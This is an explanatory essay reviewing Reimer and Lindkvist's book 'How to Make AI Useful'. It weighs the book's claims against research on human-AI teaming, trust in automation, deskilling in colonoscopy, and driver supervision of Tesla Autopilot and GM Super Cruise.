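# How to Make AI Useful, by Bryan Reimer and Magnus Lindkvist

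## What is the book, and what does it argue?

*How to Make AI Useful* is a short general book about artificial intelligence (AI) by Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Magnus Lindkvist, a Swedish futurologist. LID Publishing published it in the UK on 23 October 2025 and in the US on 25 November 2025, according to a press release from MIT's Center for Transportation and Logistics, where Reimer works (MIT CTL, 2025). Reimer and Lindkvist argue that the value of AI depends less on what the systems can do than on whether people find good uses for them and how far firms, schools and governments will change to accommodate those uses.

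Reimer came to the subject by studying drivers, which he has done for more than two decades. He founded the Advanced Vehicle Technology Consortium, in which carmakers, suppliers and policymakers study how drivers and automation work together. Lindkvist works as a speaker and trendspotter. His profile at the Copenhagen TV Festival lists a degree in business and economics from the Stockholm School of Economics, film production studies at UCLA and several earlier books, including *Minifesto* (2016) and *The Reset Book* (2023).

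The book grew out of a talk. On the Automotive Leaders Podcast in November 2025, Reimer recalled that colleagues at AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, had challenged him about 18 months earlier to say something new about the technology. *The latest advancements in decentralized learning*, an AI Sweden report of 7 May 2024, describes a keynote that fits this date. In it, Reimer recommended AI that supports or augments human intelligence over AI that replaces it, and existing methods and robust systems over new methods and over-optimised systems. In June 2024 he met Lindkvist in Lisbon, and over dinner Lindkvist asked him what he thought of AI. The two talked through the summer, started writing that autumn and were due to deliver the manuscript to their publisher by the end of March 2025. The book is sometimes dated 2024, the year they met and began to plan it, but it appeared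 later.

Lindkvist and Reimer (2025) wanted *How to Make AI Useful* to last a few years while the technology kept changing. According to the blurb, the book is an overview of AI as a concept and not a practical manual, because a manual would be out of date by publication. Lindkvist also finds what he calls "philosophical doom-mongering" interesting but of little help to leaders. The book is intended for business leaders, policymakers and anyone else who wants to ask better questions about AI without becoming a specialist. Lindkvist and Reimer later condensed the argument into an article, "From hype to usefulness", for the first 2026 issue of the management magazine Dialogue (2026). The article is also available online from the magazine's partner, the executive education provider Duke CE.

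### Capability and usefulness

In How I AI's *How an MIT Research Scientist Makes AI Useful*, a podcast interview recorded shortly before the print edition came out, Reimer said that a capability becomes useful when people can harness it to do something of value. Engineers may build an enormously capable tool, but "if no one touches it, it's not useful to anybody."

The definition has two parts, use and value, and a program can fail either one. A brilliant program that nobody uses fails the first. If staff use a program all day to produce text that their colleagues must then decipher, it fails the second. Both parts depend on more than the software, so a more capable model is not automatically more useful. Reimer gives the iPhone as an example. He says the iPod and the BlackBerry already had most of the fundamentals, and the touchscreen made them useful to many more people.

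He doesn't specify whose value counts. He speaks of a tool that enhances his own life "or society at large", and the two can conflict. A student who has a chatbot write an essay saves an evening, but the school can no longer use the essay to find out what the student knows. The publisher's description of Reimer and Lindkvist's *How to Make AI Useful* includes the question "useful for what, and for whom?" That is the right question to raise about his definition, which doesn't settle it alone.

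Reimer then complains that executives announce they need an AI strategy before they can name a problem that AI would solve. Investors reward the announcement. Developers build something that executives can see and touch, and everyone involved assumes that customers will use it. Reimer would start with the people the product is for, by standing on a street corner or sitting in a park and watching what people do. He learned from years of watching drivers that people often do what they know they should not, and that telling them to stop achieves little.

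The complaint is plausible, but the numbers Reimer cites for it are weak. On the Automotive Leaders Podcast he cited MIT research suggesting that up to 95% of AI pilots fail. In the issue of Dialogue that carries his own article, one contributor writes that 95% of pilots never get past the experimental stage, and another writes that 95% are failing. Those are different outcomes, since a company that drops an idea after a cheap trial may have spent its money well. In Building AI Boston's *“It’s About Us” with guest Bryan Reimer* (2026), a podcast from March, he added that 80% of advances in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) go beyond what businesses can use. His only source for that figure was a remark he had come across the same day.

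If AI's usefulness depends on people as well as machines, then forecasts of what AI will do to the world leave out people's part in it. Reimer describes the book's main question as what people will let AI change. By March 2026 he was asking whether "we are going to let AI change us", which is close to the wording of entrepreneur Rana el Kaliouby's endorsement of Reimer and Lindkvist. In the first version, people decide which jobs, schools and laws AI may change, while in the second they decide whether to let it change them.

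Both versions depend on a "we" that can choose. A clerk has little say when an employer installs an AI system, and the employer may feel it has little say if its competitors have already installed one. The authors' historical cases give mixed evidence on whether people can choose. In the Dialogue article, they recall that taxi lobbies fought Uber and record labels fought Napster, the early music-sharing service. The labels closed Napster through the courts, but listeners moved online anyway, and Uber survived in most of the cities that resisted it. In these cases, resistance affected the terms and timing of a technology's arrival more than whether it arrived.

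### Wow, Whoa and Grow

The book's three parts are named after phases that Reimer and Lindkvist find in the history of many technologies. In the Wow phase, people marvel at what the new technology can do. In the Whoa phase, they try to restrain it. In the Grow phase, it becomes part of ordinary life.

Under Wow, the authors sort AI's abilities into three roles. As a doer, AI automates tasks. In November 2025 Reimer thought it could handle only basic ones with fairly black-and-white answers, such as sorting email or suggesting meeting times, but he expected that to change. As a creator, it produces a draft, a poem or a picture that gives someone a place to start. As an assistant, it amplifies a skill that a person already has. Reimer sees the real value in this third role, a view he sums up as "copilot, not autopilot". The roles overlap in practice, since the person who asked for a draft still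 has to work it into something better than the person or the machine would have produced alone.

The Dialogue article describes the same abilities more boldly. It calls AI a "cognitive power loader", a machine for lifting mental weight, with which an architect can generate dozens of blueprints in an afternoon and a lawyer can scan thousands of contracts in minutes. The authors conclude from this that many barriers around the professions are social constructs. They write that doctors train for decades mainly because of regulation, and that a 12-year-old can land a Boeing 747 in Flight Simulator. This is the least convincing passage in the article. Landing a simulated airliner shows that a child can learn the controls, but airlines pay pilots to handle emergencies with passengers on board. Medical training likewise includes years of supervised decisions about real patients. Some licensing rules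 surely protect incumbents, but the authors do not say how to tell those rules from the ones that protect the public, and Reimer insists elsewhere that a car needs a standard of safety that a phone does not.

Whoa has several sources. One is fear, fed by films in which machines go wrong. Another is habit, since people who do not trust a new tool find it easier to use pen and paper. The largest is the slowness of institutions. For the book, Reimer interviewed a leader of online learning at MIT who worried that people would not let AI change education as much as it should. Reimer says technology moves fastest, people more slowly, and governments slowest, so automated vehicles were already carrying passengers in the United States while the federal government had no national framework for them and the states were taking different approaches. The pace also varies between countries. He describes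 Japanese consumers as fond of robots in a way that Americans are not, and European regulators as stricter about the flow of personal information.

On the Automotive Leaders Podcast, the interviewer, Jan Griffiths, read out a line from the book, "technical change happens fast, institutional change does not," and attributed it to "Austin's law". Reimer did not repeat the name in his reply, and no recognised law of that name covers the idea, so the label is best avoided. Writers on regulation call the lag of law behind technology "the pacing problem" (The Bridge, 2018). The nearest equivalent in management is the rule in chiefmartec's *Martec’s Law* that technology changes exponentially and organisations change logarithmically. The first curve steepens as the second flattens, so the gap between them keeps growing, and an organisation cannot adopt every new technology and has to choose. Organisations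 are said to change slowly because individuals need time to alter their thinking and groups add structures, incentives and momentum of their own. Nobody has measured these curves, so they illustrate the lag without establishing how large it is for AI.

Reimer and Lindkvist acknowledge drawing on the consulting firm Gartner's Hype Cycle, in which a technology falls from a "peak of inflated expectations" into a "trough of disillusionment". Their Whoa is wider than Gartner's trough, which covers disappointment with products that do less than people hoped. In the Dialogue article, universities, unions and firms that bill by the hour push back because AI "works too well". A page later, the authors list other problems, including unreliable outputs, lawsuits over scraped data and strain on the environment. The two sets of problems call for different responses, because better engineering can make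 outputs more reliable but will only strengthen a union's objection to a system that can already replace its members.

Reimer and Lindkvist treat all of this resistance as material for improvement, writing that a backlash is a design brief for what comes next and not a verdict on the technology. This is good advice for a manager tempted to ignore complaints, but it is too strong as a general rule, because a society can be right to reject a use of technology. Their own example of a Whoa moment is a school that bans smartphones, and such a school may want to keep its ban however phones are redesigned. In the more careful summary from MIT CTL, AI delivers progress for everyone in the Grow phase "if we let it".

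Reimer divides Grow into two components. "Filling the potholes" means fixing the problem at hand, in one office or one product. "Paving" means asking how the whole system should work over the long run, then rebuilding technology, human roles and policy together. He thinks most current work in AI, health care and finance is pothole-filling. Paving is harder, but he considers it necessary if AI is to fade into the background of life.

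The Dialogue article sees more value in setbacks. Its example for the Grow phase is Bertha Benz, who in 1888 drove her husband Karl's prototype car about 100 kilometres on roads without filling stations. She bought solvent from a pharmacy to use as fuel and improvised repairs, and her trouble on the hills led to another gear being added later. The authors write that AI is now at this "duct-tape stage" and that small fixes will gradually build trust and momentum. They advise companies to become "unlearning organisations", which question inherited ways of working, put up with messy trials and treat criticism as feedback. Such companies also look for ways to use AI to raise the minimum standard of novices' work and to extend what experts can do.

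The two accounts are compatible if patching shows people what to pave. Benz's journey revealed that the car needed another gear, and nobody could have planned filling stations before drivers ran out of fuel. But patches can also delay rebuilding, because each one makes the old system a little more bearable. Reimer and Lindkvist give no test for when a company or government should stop patching and start rebuilding.

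Meeting summaries illustrate all three phases. On the Automotive Leaders Podcast, Griffiths remarked that many car companies think they understand AI because they use it to summarise meetings, and Reimer took up the example. In the Wow phase, the software listens and writes the notes, acting as a doer and, in a small way, a creator. Reimer grants that this saves effort, but an administrative assistant used to do the same job, and the summaries now pile up in everyone's inbox. The Whoa phase begins when someone proposes to go further. Staff who have listed their tasks by hand for years would have to unlearn the habit. Some may also object to being recorded, or doubt that the software understood who had agreed to what.

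A pothole repair would be a small fix, such as a shorter summary or a rule that one person checks it before it goes out. Paving would change what a meeting produces. In Reimer's version, the software turns the discussion into a project plan that gives each person a task and a due date, and everyone is accountable for their part. In November 2025 he described this as "down the road". Most of the work he describes is outside the software, because such a plan binds people only if the organisation has decided who may approve it, who can change it and what happens when it is wrong.

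### Electricity, the PC and the smartphone

Reimer hopes that AI will amplify human ability "just as electricity, the PC, and the smartphone did", and he and Lindkvist often return to the comparison with electricity in their interviews and articles. In the Dialogue article they describe the New York Electrical Show of a century ago, where exhibitors displayed vacuum cleaners, lamps and oddities such as a bathtub full of light bulbs. Nobody there foresaw the electric guitar. Musicians at first strummed it like an acoustic one until, as they tell it, Sister Rosetta Tharpe turned her amplifier up too far and discovered feedback. They conclude that new technologies become useful late, often by accident and often through outsiders.

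The history supports some of their conclusions. Electricity needed grids and standards before it could change daily life, and cars needed roads and rules, so it is reasonable to expect that AI will also need changes around it. The history also supports their distinction between a bubble and a balloon. The tulip mania left nothing useful behind, but the railway and dot-com crashes left tracks and fibre-optic cable, and AI could likewise disappoint its investors and still leave a lasting capability. In Building AI Boston, Reimer called generative AI a "fad" that some later technique would make look old, but said the wider set of tools it belongs to would keep growing.

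But the comparison is hard to test as a forecast. If real usefulness always comes late, a disappointing year for AI counts as normal and a good one counts as an early sign. Celebrity Speakers Ltd's *Keynote Speaker Magnus Lindkvist on AI and the Future of Innovation* (2026) reports his view, after the book, that the true AI revolution has not even begun, and it is difficult to say what evidence would count against that. The examples of guitars, railways and smartphones also come to mind because they succeeded, and the authors cite even the smartphone both as a model of amplified ability and as the device that schools are banning.

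A deeper problem is the word "tool". The book's cover shows a hammer. A hammer, a power grid and a PC have no part in deciding what people use them for, and the question of what "we" will let AI change assumes the same is true of AI. The Dialogue article makes this assumption explicit by claiming that a human can do everything AI does, only more slowly. That was a sweeping claim even about the systems of 2025, and better models can make it false.

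Daniel Huttenlocher of MIT sees AI differently. In a conversation at the EmTech AI conference in 2026, transcribed by MIT, he called AI a big change because human reason had until now been "the only form of reason", and he thought it a mistake to put AI into a role made for a person. On that view, electricity is a poor comparison for the most important part of AI, because electricity does not weigh options or propose a course of action. Reimer's own example of a future meeting also fits the comparison poorly. Software that decides from a conversation what each person should do on Monday is doing some of a manager's work, and the people in the meeting would have to decide how much of that work to hand over.

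## How should people and AI share the work, and how far should AI be trusted?

Reimer's rule for how much work people should hand over to AI is "copilot, not autopilot". His clearest example is how he writes. On How I AI he called ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a member of his communications team. He writes what he wants to say, tells the chatbot who will read it and asks for edits. If he has to cut a hundred words from a thousand-word op-ed, he asks where. He may ask how the piece would strike a technical reader and then a political one, or get another view from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He told Building AI Boston that he doesn't copy and paste the results or always agree with them. He trusts his colleagues more than the chatbot, but they aren't awake at 11 o'clock at night, so he works with the chatbot first and then gives them a nearly finished draft.

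A writer on autopilot asks AI for an op-ed and sends whatever comes back. Reimer says he sees this all the time and recognises it by words that make no sense, which any editing would have removed. He starts from his own draft, so he can tell whether an AI suggestion improves the piece or only changes his meaning. Someone who starts from an AI draft has to work out what they think while reading it.

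Reimer treats a chatbot's answers as opinions: "It's not fact, it's just a really good opinion." People used to go to the library and weigh what several authors had written, and he wants them to weigh a chatbot's answers the same way. This approach works well for editing, where there is seldom one right answer and the writer is the best judge. It helps less with a question about the dose of a medicine, which has a right answer that the person asking doesn't know.

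### Do people and AI do best together?

On the Automotive Leaders Podcast, Reimer said he strongly believes that combining human skill with machine intelligence will give the best return in the long run. That could mean that a person does better with AI than without it, or that the two together do better than either alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by a medium to large margin (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the experimenters would have got better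 results by giving that one the whole task.

Results varied a great deal around that average, depending largely on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

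The results also varied by task. Combinations showed a loss when people had to choose between set options (*g* = −0.27) and seemed to show a gain when they had to create something (*g* = 0.19). The gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Reimer's own writing is therefore a favourable case for his rule, because it is a creative task and he knows better than any chatbot what he wants to say. The case is less favourable for a doctor or loan officer who receives a recommendation and makes the final decision, which is how more than 95% of the systems in the analysis worked. Only three experiments divided the task in advance and gave people and AI separate parts. Their results suggest a gain, but three experiments are too few to confirm it.

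Most of this evidence concerns older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. Later results, however, don't suggest that better AI solves the problem. In October 2026 the same research group released *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, self-updating meta-analysis. Across 1,955 results, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the combination again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The intervals of the two analyses overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown, but there is no sign that it has gone away.

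Medicine shows the same pattern. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a customised GPT system. The clinician and the system each made a diagnosis, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%. Those with the AI scored 85% if its diagnosis came first and 82% if it came second. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians using it. Using the AI clearly improved clinicians' scores, but the trial gives no evidence that adding a clinician improved on the AI alone.

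Reimer is right that AI usually improves on unaided human work, but his claim that the combination is best is wrong as a general rule, and it will become less true wherever AI overtakes the people who supervise it. In his defence, these experiments measured performance on set tasks, while he is talking about value over many years, which includes who answers for a mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that improving on the human alone is a sensible goal where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

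Reimer does not promise that sharing the work will be cheaper. Griffiths, host of the Automotive Leaders Podcast, has AI produce a first Mandarin translation of recordings, then a human translator corrects it and an audio editor works on the tone. Reimer replied that such a process might take more work in total than before, and that paying 10% more could be worth it for a better result.

### Appropriate reliance

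If good results depend on knowing when to overrule the machine, people need the right amount of trust in it. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does, and it may not match their trust. For example, an operator may trust a system but be too busy to switch it on.

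Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's ability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of overtrust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators showed distrust when they rejected automatic controllers, and they lost much of the potential benefit. Appropriate reliance also varies by function, so a writer may reasonably trust a chatbot to correct grammar but not to supply a quotation.

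Reimer is more concerned with how trust rises and falls. "Trust is built over time and eroded very quickly," he told Building AI Boston, and he fears that one colossal mistake could set AI back by decades. This is plausible for public opinion, but he treats any loss of trust as damage. For Lee and See, a loss of trust can correct trust that was too high. The crew of the Royal Majesty would have been safer if they had trusted their instruments less. Trust that grows slowly can also be misplaced, because months of good service may teach people little about the rare case in which a system fails. Reimer knows this from reversing cameras, which many drivers now use instead of turning round to look.

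He thinks transparency is the best way to build trust. Customers may dislike what a company does with their data, but if it tells them what it does and why, it has at least been honest. He sometimes accepts a "black box", a system whose inner workings people cannot follow, if they understand its objectives, its performance and the guardrails around it.

But transparency can lead people to trust AI when they shouldn't, because a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes interviews in which clinical professionals called explanations essential for sustaining their trust, especially when the AI disagreed with them. Yet in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, described in the 2026 review *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased advice from an AI made the clinicians' diagnoses 11.3 percentage points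 less accurate, and adding explanations in the form of images did not significantly reduce the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Finding out who was right may help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants got explanations and also learned the correct outcome, the human-AI combination tended to outperform either alone. When they got only explanations, it tended to fall short. Because this compares different studies, it is suggestive rather than conclusive, but it makes sense. A doctor may agree that a patch the AI has highlighted on a scan looks suspicious, but only the biopsy will show whether they are right. Of the things Reimer wants people to know about a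 black box, its performance is probably the most useful, and they need to know how it performs on their own kind of case.

### Skill erosion

People can sensibly overrule a machine only while they have the skill to judge its work, and Reimer is sure that automation will erode skills. People who let AI do all their editing, he says, will become worse editors. Rather than try to stop this, he wants society to accept that children may not learn the way their parents did, and to decide which skills it wants people to have and where AI use is appropriate.

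The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before its introduction and three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

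Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. When the doctors used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was no better than before it arrived.

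However, this was not an experiment on skill, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and finds no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

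A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Among the experienced doctors, it went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

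The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. It would be odd for people with decades of practice to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. A lapse of attention seems more likely, which is just as bad for the patient but easier to reverse.

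So Reimer is more certain than the evidence allows, at least about experienced people over a few months. Nobody in these studies used AI for a whole career or learned the job with it from the first day, and the danger may be greater for people who do. His remedy is also harder than it sounds. Any hospital would choose to keep the skill of finding adenomas. Doctors at the Polish centres even practised it regularly, doing almost half of the later examinations without AI, and detection still fell. An organisation that wants to keep a skill would also have to measure how well people perform without AI, and act if their performance drops.

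### What should organisations do?

Reimer advises companies to start with small, narrow trials, repeat them, and find out what customers value before spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars on something the business depends on. He would also trust employees to explore the tools themselves, provided they report what worked and what failed. He says AI changes too quickly for companies to wait until universities can teach it.

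He is not entirely consistent about how free this exploring should be. On How I AI he said that people learn best when they can play, and that guardrails keep them "learning within a box". On the Automotive Leaders Podcast he wanted companies to build guardrails very quickly. Narrow trials could reconcile the two views if staff play freely where mistakes matter little and follow rules where they could harm a customer.

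The guardrails are partly meant to stop what Reimer calls work slop, the low-value output people produce by abusing AI and automation. He wants companies to make it culturally unacceptable. Banning AI would not get rid of it, since he says he sometimes receives more slop from people than from machines, and he uses ChatGPT to work out what those people mean. A careless incentive could make the problem worse. Brooke Gramer, who hosts How I AI, says OpenAI has advised companies to include AI use in staff reviews. Reimer pointed out that OpenAI profits when people use more AI, but he agreed that companies should push their slower adopters. If a company rewards use alone, though, employees can earn the reward by generating text that nobody needs. It would do better to reward them for reporting what they learned from experiments, including failed ones.

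Employees will report failures only if it is safe. When Griffiths suggested that a company cannot succeed with AI until it has fixed its culture, Reimer called that fair. He complained that companies don't trust their staff, and that managers who conceal things lose their staff's trust. He also thinks AI makes a culture of blame more harmful. A decision written into software is easier to trace than one a person made on the spot, so staff have good reason to avoid making such decisions when managers are looking for someone to blame.

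The book takes its wider framework from the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (2024), which advised the US Department of Transportation. Reimer was vice chair of its AI subcommittee. The committee adopted its report on 13 December 2024, with one vote against the AI chapter and one abstention. It grouped its recommendations on AI into four areas, which the book extends to industry and other organisations:

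- Prepare the department and its partners for AI. The committee wanted an inventory of the AI already in the transport system, a survey of where staff could use it, and a decision on where the department should lead, follow or leave matters to other agencies.
- Foster a trustworthy culture. The department should publish its failures as well as its successes, give all staff access to generative AI tools and encourage experiments from the bottom up.
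- Realise the benefits of AI. Staff should help draw up a wish list of problems to solve, and the department should record the faults of present arrangements, so that it compares AI with how things really are and not with an ideal.
- Manage the risks of AI. This includes channels for whistleblowers, early-warning systems, separate risk assessments and a judgement about when binding rules should replace guidelines.

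The report is more careful about trust than Reimer's interviews are. It describes trust as something "to be continually earned over time", so whoever builds or uses the system has to keep earning it. It also treats experiments as part of the work on culture. This is more practical than fixing the culture first, which could take years. A manager who lets staff try things and admits what went wrong is already reducing some of the distrust.

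The committee proposes that the department run AI "shadows" alongside its existing processes, and formally compare the decisions people make now with those they would reach if AI did more of the analysis. This would be especially useful to a company that is unsure how to divide work between people and AI. If the comparison also included the AI working alone, managers could see whether their staff, the software or the two together did the job best before anyone had to rely on the answer.

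## What lessons does Reimer draw from cars, and does the evidence support them?

Reimer's warnings about AI come largely from watching people in cars. He told Building AI Boston that automated vehicles are in some sense many years ahead of chatbots. These vehicles do provide a long record of ordinary people supervising a machine, which most offices lack.

Most of that record concerns driver assistance, or Level 2, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In automated driving, or Level 4, the system drives without a human driver, but only in set places and conditions. Reimer thinks assistance still suits a task as complex as driving better than full automation does. But assistance depends on the driver staying attentive, which good automation makes difficult.

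### Why drivers stop watching

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and do whatever the designers could not automate. She pointed out that even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

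The same thing can happen on a highway. The system holds the lane and keeps its distance, so the driver has almost nothing to do. After enough uneventful miles, the driver starts to think the system needs no watching, and their eyes and thoughts wander. When the car meets something it cannot handle, the driver has to notice the problem, work out what the car is doing about it, and act. In Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, NASA's Stephen Casner says a driver has one second when something pops up in front of the car. A better system fails less often, but it also gives the driver more reason to stop watching.

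Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, hit a lorry turning across the road. That April he had posted a video in which he credited Autopilot with preventing a collision with another lorry, and said he hadn't been watching that direction. Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla's Autopilot* argues that such successes lull drivers, and that warning them to stay alert is not enough because the technology itself has to be "easy to use well, and hard to use poorly".

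### Super Cruise and Autopilot

Reimer's example of a company doing this well is General Motors (GM). Its Super Cruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, while a camera checks that they are watching the road. On How I AI, he described it as built around the driver. He said Tesla put technology first and early on "left the human completely out of the equation", though it has since brought the driver back in a little. He also said Super Cruise has had far fewer incidents than Tesla's system. That comparison proves little by itself, because the number of incidents also depends on how many cars have each system, how far they travel and on which roads.

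The US regulator's findings are stronger evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*, NHTSA looked at 956 crashes and set aside more than half, because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, someone else was at fault or the crash was not relevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something. In most of the crashes NHTSA analysed, the driver had not braked or steered to avoid the hazard. The agency, as quoted in Tesla Club Sweden's *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*, called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with such a permissive system.

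Tesla has partly conceded the point. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla concluded in its December 2023 recall filing that Autopilot's controls may be insufficient in certain circumstances. The recall was a software update that, according to Teslarati, included more prominent alerts, extra checks and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. But Tesla also defends the system's safety record, and has claimed that a car with Autopilot on is nearly ten times less likely to have an accident than the average car. Critics dispute this because, as Electrek explains, drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where accidents are less common than on city roads.

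The dispute continues. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, listing 20 crashes. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a lawmaker urged the agency in September to address misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal records in which one of the two systems was reported to be on. The records are heavily redacted, and a system can be on without causing the crash. Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver in another fatal crash had overridden Full Self-Driving.

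The best independent comparison is *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. It rates 14 systems on how well they keep the driver involved, not on how well they drive. Only one, from Lexus, earned an acceptable rating overall.

| IIHS rating | Super Cruise | Autopilot | Full Self-Driving (Beta) |
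|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Marginal | Poor | Poor |
| Driver monitoring | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Attention reminders | Good | Poor | Acceptable |
| Emergency procedures | Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Lane changes | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Resuming after a stop | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |
| Shared steering | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Use of other safety features | Good | Poor | Poor |

Reimer is right that Super Cruise is the better design, but the gap is narrower than he suggests. Super Cruise responds well once it detects that the driver isn't watching, and it was the only one of the 14 systems to meet every requirement for emergencies, which include slowing the car, calling for help and not restarting. Yet it scored poorly on driver monitoring, the feature that is supposed to set it apart. Engineers tested this by covering the camera, hiding the driver's face, looking down and holding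 a phone-sized foam block. The ratings apply to the 2023–24 GMC Sierra and the 2021–23 Tesla Model 3, and the Tesla software predated the recall, so both companies' current systems may do better.

Good monitoring does not guarantee safety either. Ford's systems came closest to passing the monitoring tests, but Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) mention recent fatal collisions involving Ford's BlueCruise as well as Autopilot.

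No one has shown that driver assistance of this kind prevents crashes, either. In IIHS (2024), the institute's president compares it to power windows or heated seats. The institute's studies of BMW and Nissan cars found no convincing benefit. Nissans with the system crashed less on highways, but they also crashed less on slow roads where drivers would seldom have used it. In Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024), GM calls Super Cruise an enhancement to the driving experience, not a safety feature. Reimer was more hopeful on the Automotive Leaders Podcast, where he said that such systems, properly developed and deployed, probably help with safety too.

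### What MIT researchers saw inside the cars

Two studies from Reimer's group at MIT seem to contradict each other. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman and colleagues (2019) used cameras to record Tesla drivers over 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified about 8,700 "tricky situations". Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they concluded that the driver had done so every time. In *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, Rei adds that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of cases and reacted quickly in another 4.5%.

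This result is reassuring, but the sample is small. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot. If they missed one tricky situation every 37,500 miles on average, which is about three years of driving for a typical American, a study this size would still have a 5% chance of recording none. The researchers also looked only at moments when Autopilot disengaged, so they would not have counted a driver who failed to notice a hazard, did nothing and came to no harm.

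Edward Niedermeyer raises a further objection in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*. The researchers had recruited some owners through online forums, where Tesla enthusiasts gather, and had screened and trained the drivers who borrowed MIT's cars. Niedermeyer admits that he distrusts Fridman, but the objection doesn't depend on that. He also notes the researchers' suggestion that drivers may have stayed alert because they knew Autopilot's flaws. If so, the finding may not hold for a system with fewer flaws.

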